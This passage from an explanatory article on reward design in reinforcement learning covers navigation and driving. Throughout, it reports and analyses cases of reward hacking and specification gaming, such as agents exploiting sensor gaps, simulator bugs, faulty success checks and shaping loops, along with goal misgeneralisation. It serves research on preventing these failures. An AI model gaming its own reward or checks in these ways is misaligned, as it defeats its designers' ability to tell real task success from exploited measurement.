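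*Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) makes the arrival reward at least as large as the penalty per step multiplied by the maximum number of steps in an episode. The designer can apply this rule without knowing the route. The agents in this project lose 0.0001 per step, lose 0.5 for a collision and gain 1 for arriving. The rule therefore holds for episodes of up to 10,000 steps, and any agent that arrives within that limit earns more than one that crashes.

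The rule can set the bonus much higher than necessary. On the wall grid, no cell is more than 6 from the target, so with a limit of 20 moves the rule would set the bonus at 120, although the threshold without discounting is 9. A very large bonus can leave smaller penalties with little effect, including those for passing close to obstacles.

The bonus also doesn't help an agent that has never reached the target, because the agent has never received it. On the near side of the wall, the agent loses at least 3 points per move. Crashing is the best behaviour it has found so far, and each crash ends the attempt before it can discover the gap. The bonus makes reaching the target the best behaviour overall, but crashing remains a local optimum.

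Signed progress removes the cause of this problem. The crash then scores 1 − 10 = −9 and the safe route scores 4, even without an arrival bonus. The agent is no longer penalized for time spent far from the target, so it can't avoid such penalties by ending the episode early.

Agents have also ended games early for similar reasons. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that killed itself at the end of the first level of the video game Road Runner to avoid losing in the second. A navigation agent in *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) avoided collision penalties by spinning in place rather than ending the episode early.

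A designer could let the episode continue after a crash, so that crashing no longer ends the penalties. But ending an episode early can also prevent unwanted behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose episodes normally end when its body drops too low. The researchers removed this rule while searching for many different ways of walking, which they classified by how long each foot touched the ground. They had thought zero contact was impossible, but the humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with both feet almost entirely off the ground.

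### Measuring the wrong thing

Even a sound reward formula gives the wrong reward if the measurements fed into it are wrong. The best-known example is an anecdote that *Specification Gaming Examples* takes from a tweet, with no paper or data behind it. The tweet's writer wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to get around without bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that was rewarded for speed and penalised when the bumper sensors registered a hit. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back to detect collisions.

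Whether or not the story is accurate, a collision penalty triggered by a bumper applies only where there is a bumper. Similarly, a program that detected collisions using a laser scanner covering only the front half of a robot would miss collisions at the back.

Here are the vacuum cleaner and some other cases in which the measurement could be satisfied without the task.

| What the designer wanted | What the reward depended on | What the agent did |
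|---|---|---|
| A vacuum cleaner that avoids collisions | Speed and the front bumpers | Drove backwards |
| A red Lego brick on top of a blue one | Height of the red brick's underside | Turned the red brick upside down |
| A claw that grasps an object | Human judgements of video clips | Held the claw between the camera and the object |
| A game character that finds the Oracle | An Oracle symbol next to the character | Hallucinated an Oracle |
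| A game character that explores | Screens that looked new | Stayed near moving flowers and water |

In the Lego task, an agent could earn reward by turning a red brick over instead of stacking it on a blue one. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward was based on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the agent was not touching the brick. Stacking the red brick on a blue brick of the same size would put that face one brick above the table. Turning the red brick over puts the face at about the same height and is much easier than stacking it. A better specification would also require the red brick to be the right way up and in line with the blue one.

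The agent controlling the claw learned from human judgments instead of a formula. Dharna and colleagues recount that evaluators compared short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The evaluators saw the scene from only one camera, and they were fooled when the claw was between the camera and the object, because the two overlapped in the picture although they were apart in space. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

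The Oracle case concerns the test for arrival. In NetHack, an old dungeon game, the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle somewhere on levels 4 to 9. To help it explore, Klissarov and colleagues added a learned reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on a task where earlier methods often failed.

The researchers then found that the agent stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made the character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance. Eventually a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as reaching the Oracle.

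The error was in the check for the true reward, so even a policy-invariant shaping reward would not have fixed it. Shaping may even have helped the agent find this shortcut, which earlier agents had not found, since the researchers suspected that the extra reward improved exploration. The success rate used the same faulty check, so it did not reveal the error either.

Whidden rewarded an agent playing *Pokémon Red* whenever the screen differed enough from those it had already seen, hoping the agent would explore the game world. The agent left its starting room, then stayed in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and people, because the animations kept producing images that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

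### Exploiting the simulator

Dharna and colleagues separate faults in the reward from faults in the environment. Designers usually fix a reward fault by changing the reward, and an environment fault by fixing a bug or adding a missing constraint. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since either kind of fix can often correct the same behaviour.

Agents trained in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, learned to slide along walls, because the simulator let an agent that hit a wall at an angle keep moving along its surface. The agents reached the target, and their distance to it fell as the designer intended, but a real robot that drives into a wall usually stops or gets stuck. Turning off sliding in the simulator makes the shortcut useless. A collision penalty could also discourage it, but the designer would then have to balance that penalty against the reward for progress.

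In another case from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it moved the table instead. The block ended up in the right place, so a reward based only on the block's position would be the same as if the arm had slid it.

The StarCraft agents also found a fault in the environment. In early experiments without reward shaping, they learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. Their rewards rose steadily, so the researchers at first thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

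A distance-based penalty can also help correct unwanted behavior. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area had no edge, so some hiders picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents based on how far they went outside it.

An agent can exploit a shaping reward even when the best behaviour has not changed. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, OpenAI rewarded an agent for obtaining items on the way to harder goals. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close its inventory at the right moment. This made the item appear in the inventory and earned the reward, although the agent had not made the item and could not use it.

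Without a working crafting table, the agent could not make a pickaxe or earn the rewards that came after it, so crafting a real table led to a much higher total. The false item was a local optimum for this agent, like standing at (2,3) on the wall grid. Another version had first learned from the opening minutes of human games and already knew how to craft, so it avoided this optimum even though the reward still had the same fault.

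### Learning a wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward has no flaws. Suppose the agent on the wall grid can observe where the target is, but the target is always at (5,3) during training. "Go to the target" and "go to (5,3)" then earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either.

If the designer later moves the target to (1,5), an agent that learned the second rule will still walk skilfully round the wall to (5,3), which is now the wrong place. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The usual example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents often ran past it to the end.

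The reward helps to distinguish this from reward hacking. The boat in the lagoon had a high score while it failed to race, but the agent at (5,3) receives no reward once the target has moved, because the reward still measures the right thing. The designer has to move the target during training, since changing the reward formula would not help. Distance-based shaping would not help either if the target stayed in one place, because the distance to the target would equal the distance to (5,3) in every training episode.

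## How should progress be weighed against collisions?

A designer who rewards progress and penalises collisions has to decide how much progress one collision should cancel out. If the penalty is too small, an agent can score well by driving recklessly, despite crashing. If it is too large, an agent that can't yet drive safely scores best by standing still, so it never learns to drive.

*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports problems with both high and low collision penalties when training simulated agents to pass each other in a narrow hallway. With a high penalty, the agents avoided a wide region around every obstacle. This region could cover the whole hallway, so the agents never entered, even though the goal was at the other end. With a low penalty, they learned to collide deliberately because that stopped them from losing more reward. The incentive to collide was strong because an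 agent often has to back up to let others through, and it loses a lot of reward by doing so.

A moderate collision penalty can reduce collisions. In *The One RING* (2024), a penalty of 0.1 lowered an indoor robot's collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free runs from 46.9% to 60.6%.

### Kilometres per collision

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test that converts a collision penalty into a distance. The test compares a car that completes its trip, one that crashes halfway and one that stays parked.

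Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, and a collision costs C points and ends the trip. Without discounting, a completed trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − C, and staying parked returns 0. If the car completes n trips for every crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10n + 5 − C = 0

This gives n = (C − 5)/10. The car has then driven 10n + 5 kilometres for each collision, which equals C. The break-even point is therefore C kilometres per collision, and the length of the trip cancels out. (Knox and colleagues write the same condition with p, the probability of completing a trip, so that n = p/(1 − p).)

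With a collision penalty of C = 100, driving scores the same as staying parked if the car completes 9.5 trips per collision, or travels 100 km per collision. With C = 1,000,000, the car must complete 99,999.5 trips per collision, or travel a million kilometres, to match that score. If C is below 5, driving scores better than staying parked even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

Knox and colleagues compare such distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Their figures imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and about 75,000 km for a sober one. The next table gives the average points per kilometre for drivers of different skill. The first and last rows are made up for comparison, and a parked car always gets 0.

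| Driver | Km per collision | C = 1 | C = 100 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained car | 2 | 0.5 | −49 | −499,999 |
| Drunk 16- to 17-year-old | about 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −499 |
| Sober 16- to 17-year-old | about 75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −12 |
| Very safe car | 2,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

No single value of the collision penalty C suits both an untrained car and a trained one. A penalty of 100 is far too low for a public road, because driving like a drunk teenager scores much better than staying parked, and driving like a sober one scores only about 5% higher still. Yet the same penalty is too high for the untrained car, which loses 49 points for every kilometre it drives.

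### Driving rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They were confident that 13 of the papers used shaping. The shaping terms rewarded behavior such as staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

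For ten of the papers, they reconstructed the reward in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best behaviour. In one of the ten, the car could not collide, which left nine rewards to test. Here are the returns for four of them.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
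| CARLA driving simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Planner with high-level driving decisions (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Under seven of the nine rewards, including the first two in the table, crashing halfway through a trip scores higher than staying parked. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, so half of a 1 km trip earns 500 points. The penalty for destroying the car is 0.00002 points, plus 2 points for leaving the lane. Under the 2020 reward, the parked car loses thousands of points for not moving at the desired speed.

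A completed trip still scores highest under all nine rewards, so a car that could arrive safely would have no reason to crash. But the rewards also score driving above not driving when the risk of a crash is too high.

The other two rewards rank the three outcomes correctly but require very little safety. The intersection reward breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision. LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards, but even it breaks even at 1.02 km per collision, which is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

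The return that Knox and colleagues print for a crash in the LeTS-Drive calculation, −515.71, leaves out the car's speed, which the crash penalty depends on. Including it gives about −2,342, the value that produces their break-even distance of 1.02 km, so the slip doesn't affect their result. The break-even distance depends on the time limit, because the parked car loses points until time runs out. Doubling the limit from two minutes to four would lower the distance to about 0.42 km.

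Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting in their calculations, although nearly all the projects trained with it, and they often had to assume a trip length of 1 km. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing game, where road safety is not the right standard. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count. None of these problems comes close to accounting for a 2,000-fold difference.

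### Do later rewards do better?

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving projects use a fixed, hand-set collision penalty. They point out that this number is hard to interpret alone, because its effect depends on all the other rewards, and that a slow scrape gets the same penalty as a fast collision with a pedestrian. They recommend combining a collision penalty that reflects severity with a continuous term for risk, such as the time left before a collision at the current speeds. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most common terms.

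Knox and colleagues' test also applies to newer rewards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the episode continues after a collision. A car that collides once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it gets for staying parked. If a collision always prevented arrival, three completed trips and four crashes would total 0, the same as staying parked.

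*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, three arrivals offset five collisions with pedestrians. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a separate limit on risk, so the whole system may not behave as these rewards alone suggest.

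*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and replaces all the reward for a stretch with −5 if there is a collision, so progress just before a crash can't make up for it. The designer still has to decide how many good stretches should outweigh a bad one. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a stricter ranking, with safety above progress and progress above comfort, so that no reward can increase once the situation is unsafe.

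A designer could also set the weights by estimating the financial value of every outcome to everyone affected, as Knox and colleagues suggest. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of driving were worth $1, driving would be worthwhile only if fatal collisions happened less than once every 11.6 million kilometres. This method replaces an arbitrary weight with one that people can debate, but it requires a price for every kind of harm, and the untrained car would still earn the most reward by staying parked.

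### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A good fixed weight may be hard to find, even by searching. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept the average return above 75% of the return without a penalty. In a simulated car task, even the smallest weight, 0.3, did not keep the return above that level.

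*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer specify an acceptable amount of harm instead. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets a maximum collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car stays within it.

Formally, each step has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle. The agent maximises its expected total reward, J_r, while keeping its expected total cost, J_c, at or below a limit d. A common method trains the agent on the combined objective

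J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where the *multiplier* λ plays the part of the fine. After each round of training, the program adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The multiplier λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose a car has three ways of driving, and the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip.

| Behaviour | Reward per trip | Collisions per trip |
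|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.05 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |

Careful driving is better than fast driving when λ is above 8. If the car drives fast, λ rises past 8 and the car switches to careful driving. Its collisions then fall below the limit, so λ drops until fast driving is better again. The best policy within the limit drives fast on one trip in five and carefully on the rest, but a learner may swing between the two extremes without settling on this mixture.

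The car can also freeze again, because staying parked is better than careful driving when λ is above 160. If an untrained car averages 3 collisions per trip and η is 50, λ rises by 145 in the first round and reaches 290 in the second. Once the car is parked, λ falls by only 5 per round, so λ takes 26 rounds to get back to 160.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that multiplier methods are sensitive to this step size, which can make training unstable or give a poor balance between safety and performance. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps between extremes even when the cost is known exactly. Its method makes the multiplier respond smoothly. Another remedy, PID control, adds damping and a response to the trend in costs, but the strength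 of each has to be tuned.

### What a safe policy gives up

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested these methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. With an adjustable multiplier, PPO's average excess over the cost limit was only 2.6% of that of ordinary PPO, which ignored costs, but its return was only 24% of ordinary PPO's. CPO, another constrained method, kept 78% of the return but still had 59% of the excess cost.

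Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *CRAX*, a successor benchmark. They trained agents on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. They called a method safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column counts how often each method had the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe | Best safe reward |
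|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |

The adjustable multiplier was again the safest method and again earned little reward. Safety does not explain all of the lost reward. On a box-pushing task, three constrained methods earned rewards of between 25 and 34, which rose to about 81 after a change to an ordinary PPO setting. In one navigation episode, another constrained method reached 31 goals while avoiding most of the hazards, compared with 33 goals for an agent that drove straight through the hazards.

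An adjustable multiplier can perform worse than a fixed one. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a simulated Ant robot trained with an adjustable multiplier in a single run reached a return of 2,715 during training, but its final policy scored −628. Policies trained with a fixed multiplier averaged 2,656 over three runs. The paper does not claim that fixed multipliers are generally better.

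### What the limit leaves open

The designer still has to define the cost and choose the limit. Tomilin and colleagues set theirs at 25. In the example above, a car that met the limit would still crash once every ten trips. The limit also applies to the average cost, and an average of 1 per trip can mean one scrape on every trip or ten scrapes on every tenth trip. Ray and colleagues note that designers can instead limit the chance of a high cost, or the average cost of the worst episodes.

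It is also hard to measure whether a car meets a strict limit. A limit of one collision per 100,000 km is 0.0001 collisions per 10 km trip. If the program adjusts the multiplier after every 1,000 trips, a car that exactly meets this limit will have no collisions in about nine batches out of ten. The multiplier then drifts down most of the time and jumps up after an occasional crash.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that separating the two still helps, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever task the robot has, and because a program can learn costs as well as rewards from human judgements. The objection still holds for any harm that the cost leaves out. A run-time filter like the one on the drone can block unsafe commands without any weight in the reward, but its designer also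 has to define what is unsafe.

### Penalising known exploits

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) used a separate cost to correct reward hacking. A robot on a 5 by 5 grid had to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its proxy reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty, so the robot could gain reward by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up and never delivering it.

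The robot trained on this reward, with potential-based shaping to guide it to the dirt and the bin, covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then defined a penalty of 1 for covering dirt and 1 for still carrying dirt at the end, and subtracted twice this penalty from the reward. The robot trained on the new reward covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

Although Osei describes this as constrained learning, the multiplier stayed fixed at 2. Besides the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back toward that of the first robot. The penalty discouraged cheating, but the robot also needed demonstrations to find the longer, honest route.

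Osei proves that, for this grid, the total proxy reward equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. If the designer capped the total cost at K, the number of deliveries would therefore be at most K below the proxy reward. Osei did not test such a cap.

The same equation implies that the second robot ended the episode still carrying a piece of dirt, although Osei writes that it no longer abandoned any. The robot gained 3 points of proxy reward, made 2 deliveries, had a cost of 1 and covered nothing. Discounting may have contributed to this fault. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 counts for less than 1 point if it is at least 14 steps away, so picking up dirt early is worthwhile even if the robot never delivers it.

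The penalty worked as well as it did because Osei knew both ways of cheating and could detect each one. A designer who didn't know about the rug would not have known what to penalise. The experiment also used only one layout.

### Raising the weight during training

To keep the car from freezing, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty, so that an unskilled car keeps driving, and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A good starting policy or carefully designed shaping could also help the car get past the stage where parking seems best.

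In the example with 1 point per kilometre, a car that drives D kilometres per collision earns 1 − C/D points per kilometre. If the designer keeps C at half of D, the car always earns 0.5 points per kilometre. The untrained car, with D = 2, would start with a penalty of 1, and the penalty could reach 1,000,000 only when the car managed 2,000,000 km per collision. If the car stopped improving at 75,000 km per collision, a final penalty of 1,000,000 would make it park, which would be the right result by the designer's own standard.

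*Decoupling Task and Behavior* tests a weight that rises during training, though not on collisions. Its agents first train only on task rewards. Once their progress levels off, the program gradually adds rewards for behaviour such as smooth movement. It stores the two kinds of reward separately, so it can recalculate the total reward for past experience whenever the weight changes.

For a simulated mobile robot, the added terms concerned speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path. The schedule raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. The researchers left out a collision penalty because, in their tests, it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

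The schedule's benefit depended on the final weight of the behaviour terms. On four robot-arm tasks, the schedule raised success from 62.1% to 97.6% when these terms made up a quarter of the combined reward, but success was near zero with or without it when they made up three quarters. The designer also has to decide which terms belong to the task, when to switch and how fast to raise the weight, although the exact timing made little difference as long as the first stage was long enough.

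Two navigation projects make the consequences of collisions more severe as training progresses. In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent first explores without a collision penalty while a network learns to predict collisions from camera images. It then trains with a penalty based on those predictions. *SEA-Nav* instead changes how likely a collision is to end the episode. The chance is low early in training and rises as the four-legged robot gets better at reaching its goals. Both methods allow many early collisions, so they suit simulation better than training on a real road.

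A designer can also choose the weight after training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated car a random collision weight between 0 and 1 and include that weight in what the car observes, so a single policy learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously. They did this to fill the simulated roads with varied drivers, but a designer could run the same policy with a chosen weight. The range of weights still limits how cautious the policy can be. At 10 m/s, the largest penalty for hitting another car is 2 points, as much as the car earns by reaching eight waypoints.

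## Does better optimisation make a wrong reward worse?

Better optimisation can free a stalled agent, but it makes the agent perform worse when the wrong behaviour earns more reward. On the wall grid, the same improvements in planning can get one agent round the wall and make another arrive later and later.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues quote the popular version in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023): "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their example, students who know more usually score higher on an exam, but under enough pressure some will cheat to raise their scores.

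Distance to the target is a measure of this kind. Suppose a designer watches a hundred untrained robots wander around a room. The robots that come closest to the target are mostly the ones that reach it, so closeness is a good way to pick the best wanderer. But training on closeness searches through far more behaviours, including some that untrained robots would rarely show. One example is hovering just outside the success radius, which scores well on closeness but fails the task.

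How bad this gets depends on how large the errors in the measure can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. Picking the highest scores still picks good behaviour if extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes. But if they are much more common, the highest scores are mostly error, and selecting harder lowers the true result. This makes a repeatable bonus risky, because the agent can collect it in a loop for the whole episode but can reach the target only once.

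### When is a proxy hackable?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

The table compares three policies on the wall grid with γ = 0.9. Both proxies include the reward of 1 for arriving. One adds 1 for every move toward the target, and the other adds potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the Manhattan distance.

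| Policy | True return | With one-sided progress | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to (2,3) and stay there | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Take the eight-move route | 0.478 | 4.46 | 4.478 |
| Shuttle between (1,3) and (2,3) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |

One-sided progress is a hackable proxy, because switching from the route to the shuttle raises the proxy return by 0.80 and lowers the true return by 0.478. A designer who compared only the first two policies would trust it, because both returns rise together between those two. Potential-based shaping adds 4 to the return of every policy, so no switch can move the two returns in opposite directions.

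Very few other proxies are safe in this sense. Suppose a robot's true reward is 10 for arriving, 6 for stopping safely on the way and 0 for crashing, and the proxy gives 10 for arriving and 0 for anything else. The proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, but it treats stopping and crashing as equal. A robot that always stops safely gets 0 from the proxy and 6 from the true reward. A robot that arrives in one attempt out of ten and crashes in the other nine averages 1 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

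In the general argument, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The point's coordinates are the discounted number of times the policy collects each reward. The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its count, so it measures how far the point lies in the reward function's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. When the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, there is room to take that step.

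Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, improving the proxy can lower the true reward unless the two rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of those sets contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the whole ranking.

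A finite list of policies leaves gaps between the points that represent their visit counts, so a simpler proxy can be unhackable. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because the proxy then scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that a simpler, unhackable proxy exists for any finite list with at least two different sets of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the points must not all lie on one line. This rules out lists of two policies, for which a proxy can only keep the true ranking, reverse it or score both policies equally.

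Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. Under it, a proxy is hackable even if no training run would make the harmful switch. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how often agents will exploit a given reward, which has to be measured in experiments.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. These rewards had three kinds of error, which also occur in distance rewards.

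| Kind of error | Traffic example | Counterpart in a distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a collision penalty |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed instead of commuting time | Straight-line distance instead of travel time |
| Scope: the right quantity over too small an area | Speed measured only near a merge | Collisions measured only at the front bumper |

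They trained agents on each proxy with networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, while agents with larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose ten cars are driving at 30 m/s and would slow to 25 m/s to let one car in. If the car merges, the average speed is 25 m/s. If it stops, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3 m/s, so stopping earns a higher reward even though the car never reaches its destination.

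A test on smaller agents would not have revealed this fault. Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward might have, because it was negative in this task. But this check can miss other faults, since Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the two rewards were positively correlated.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other resources. In Riverraid, longer training on a misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the car's acceleration and more testing for infections in the epidemic also lowered the true reward. But the proxy reward did not clearly rise in those two experiments, so it is hard to attribute the losses to better optimisation of the proxy.

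One of the five harmful cases depends on which measure is chosen as the true reward. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but raised the cost by using more insulin. A later study by other researchers used the same simulator with health as the true reward and insulin cost as the proxy.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

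Karwowski and colleagues represented policies as points to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. As a simplified example, suppose a robot's behaviour has two features, progress p and clearance c, which cannot be negative and cannot add up to more than 3. The proxy is 2p + c, and the true reward is p + 2c, so the designer has given progress too much weight.

| Stage of training | p | c | Proxy | True reward |
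|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

At first the robot can improve both progress and clearance, and both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once it can no longer improve both together, it can raise the proxy reward only by giving up clearance for progress, and the true reward falls.

Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Here the angle is about 37° and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 per unit before the limit and 0.71 along it, so the robot stops at p = 2 and c = 1, where its true reward is 4. (The printed pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round. The theorem has it right.)

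The rule is pessimistic because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the true reward were 3p + c, which is also within 37° of the proxy, stopping at the limit would give 7, while continuing would give 9.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids and random networks of states, using randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. As they moved from random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Early stopping prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often a distance reward will fail.

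### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers judge a proxy by imagining some ordinary behaviour, such as normal human driving, which the paper calls the *base policy*. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. This test is looser than Skalse and colleagues', since a proxy can rank some policies wrongly and still pass. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

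If the correlation is r, the change in true reward has a guaranteed minimum:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how differently the two policies spend their time. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.44, the true reward rises by at least 0.35. With a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 16, the lower bound on the change is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

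Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy return during training. This penalty rises steeply for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the base policy spends 1% of its time just outside the success radius and the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, χ² is about 249. Between the same two cases, the KL divergence, a more common measure of difference, rises only from 1.6 to 2.8.

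The more usual penalty, often used in training language models, compares the actions the two policies would choose in the same state. It can miss small differences that add up over time. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step took patients far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better, so values closer to zero are better in the first three columns. In the tomato task, a small grid world, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing where all the plants appear to be watered.

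| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
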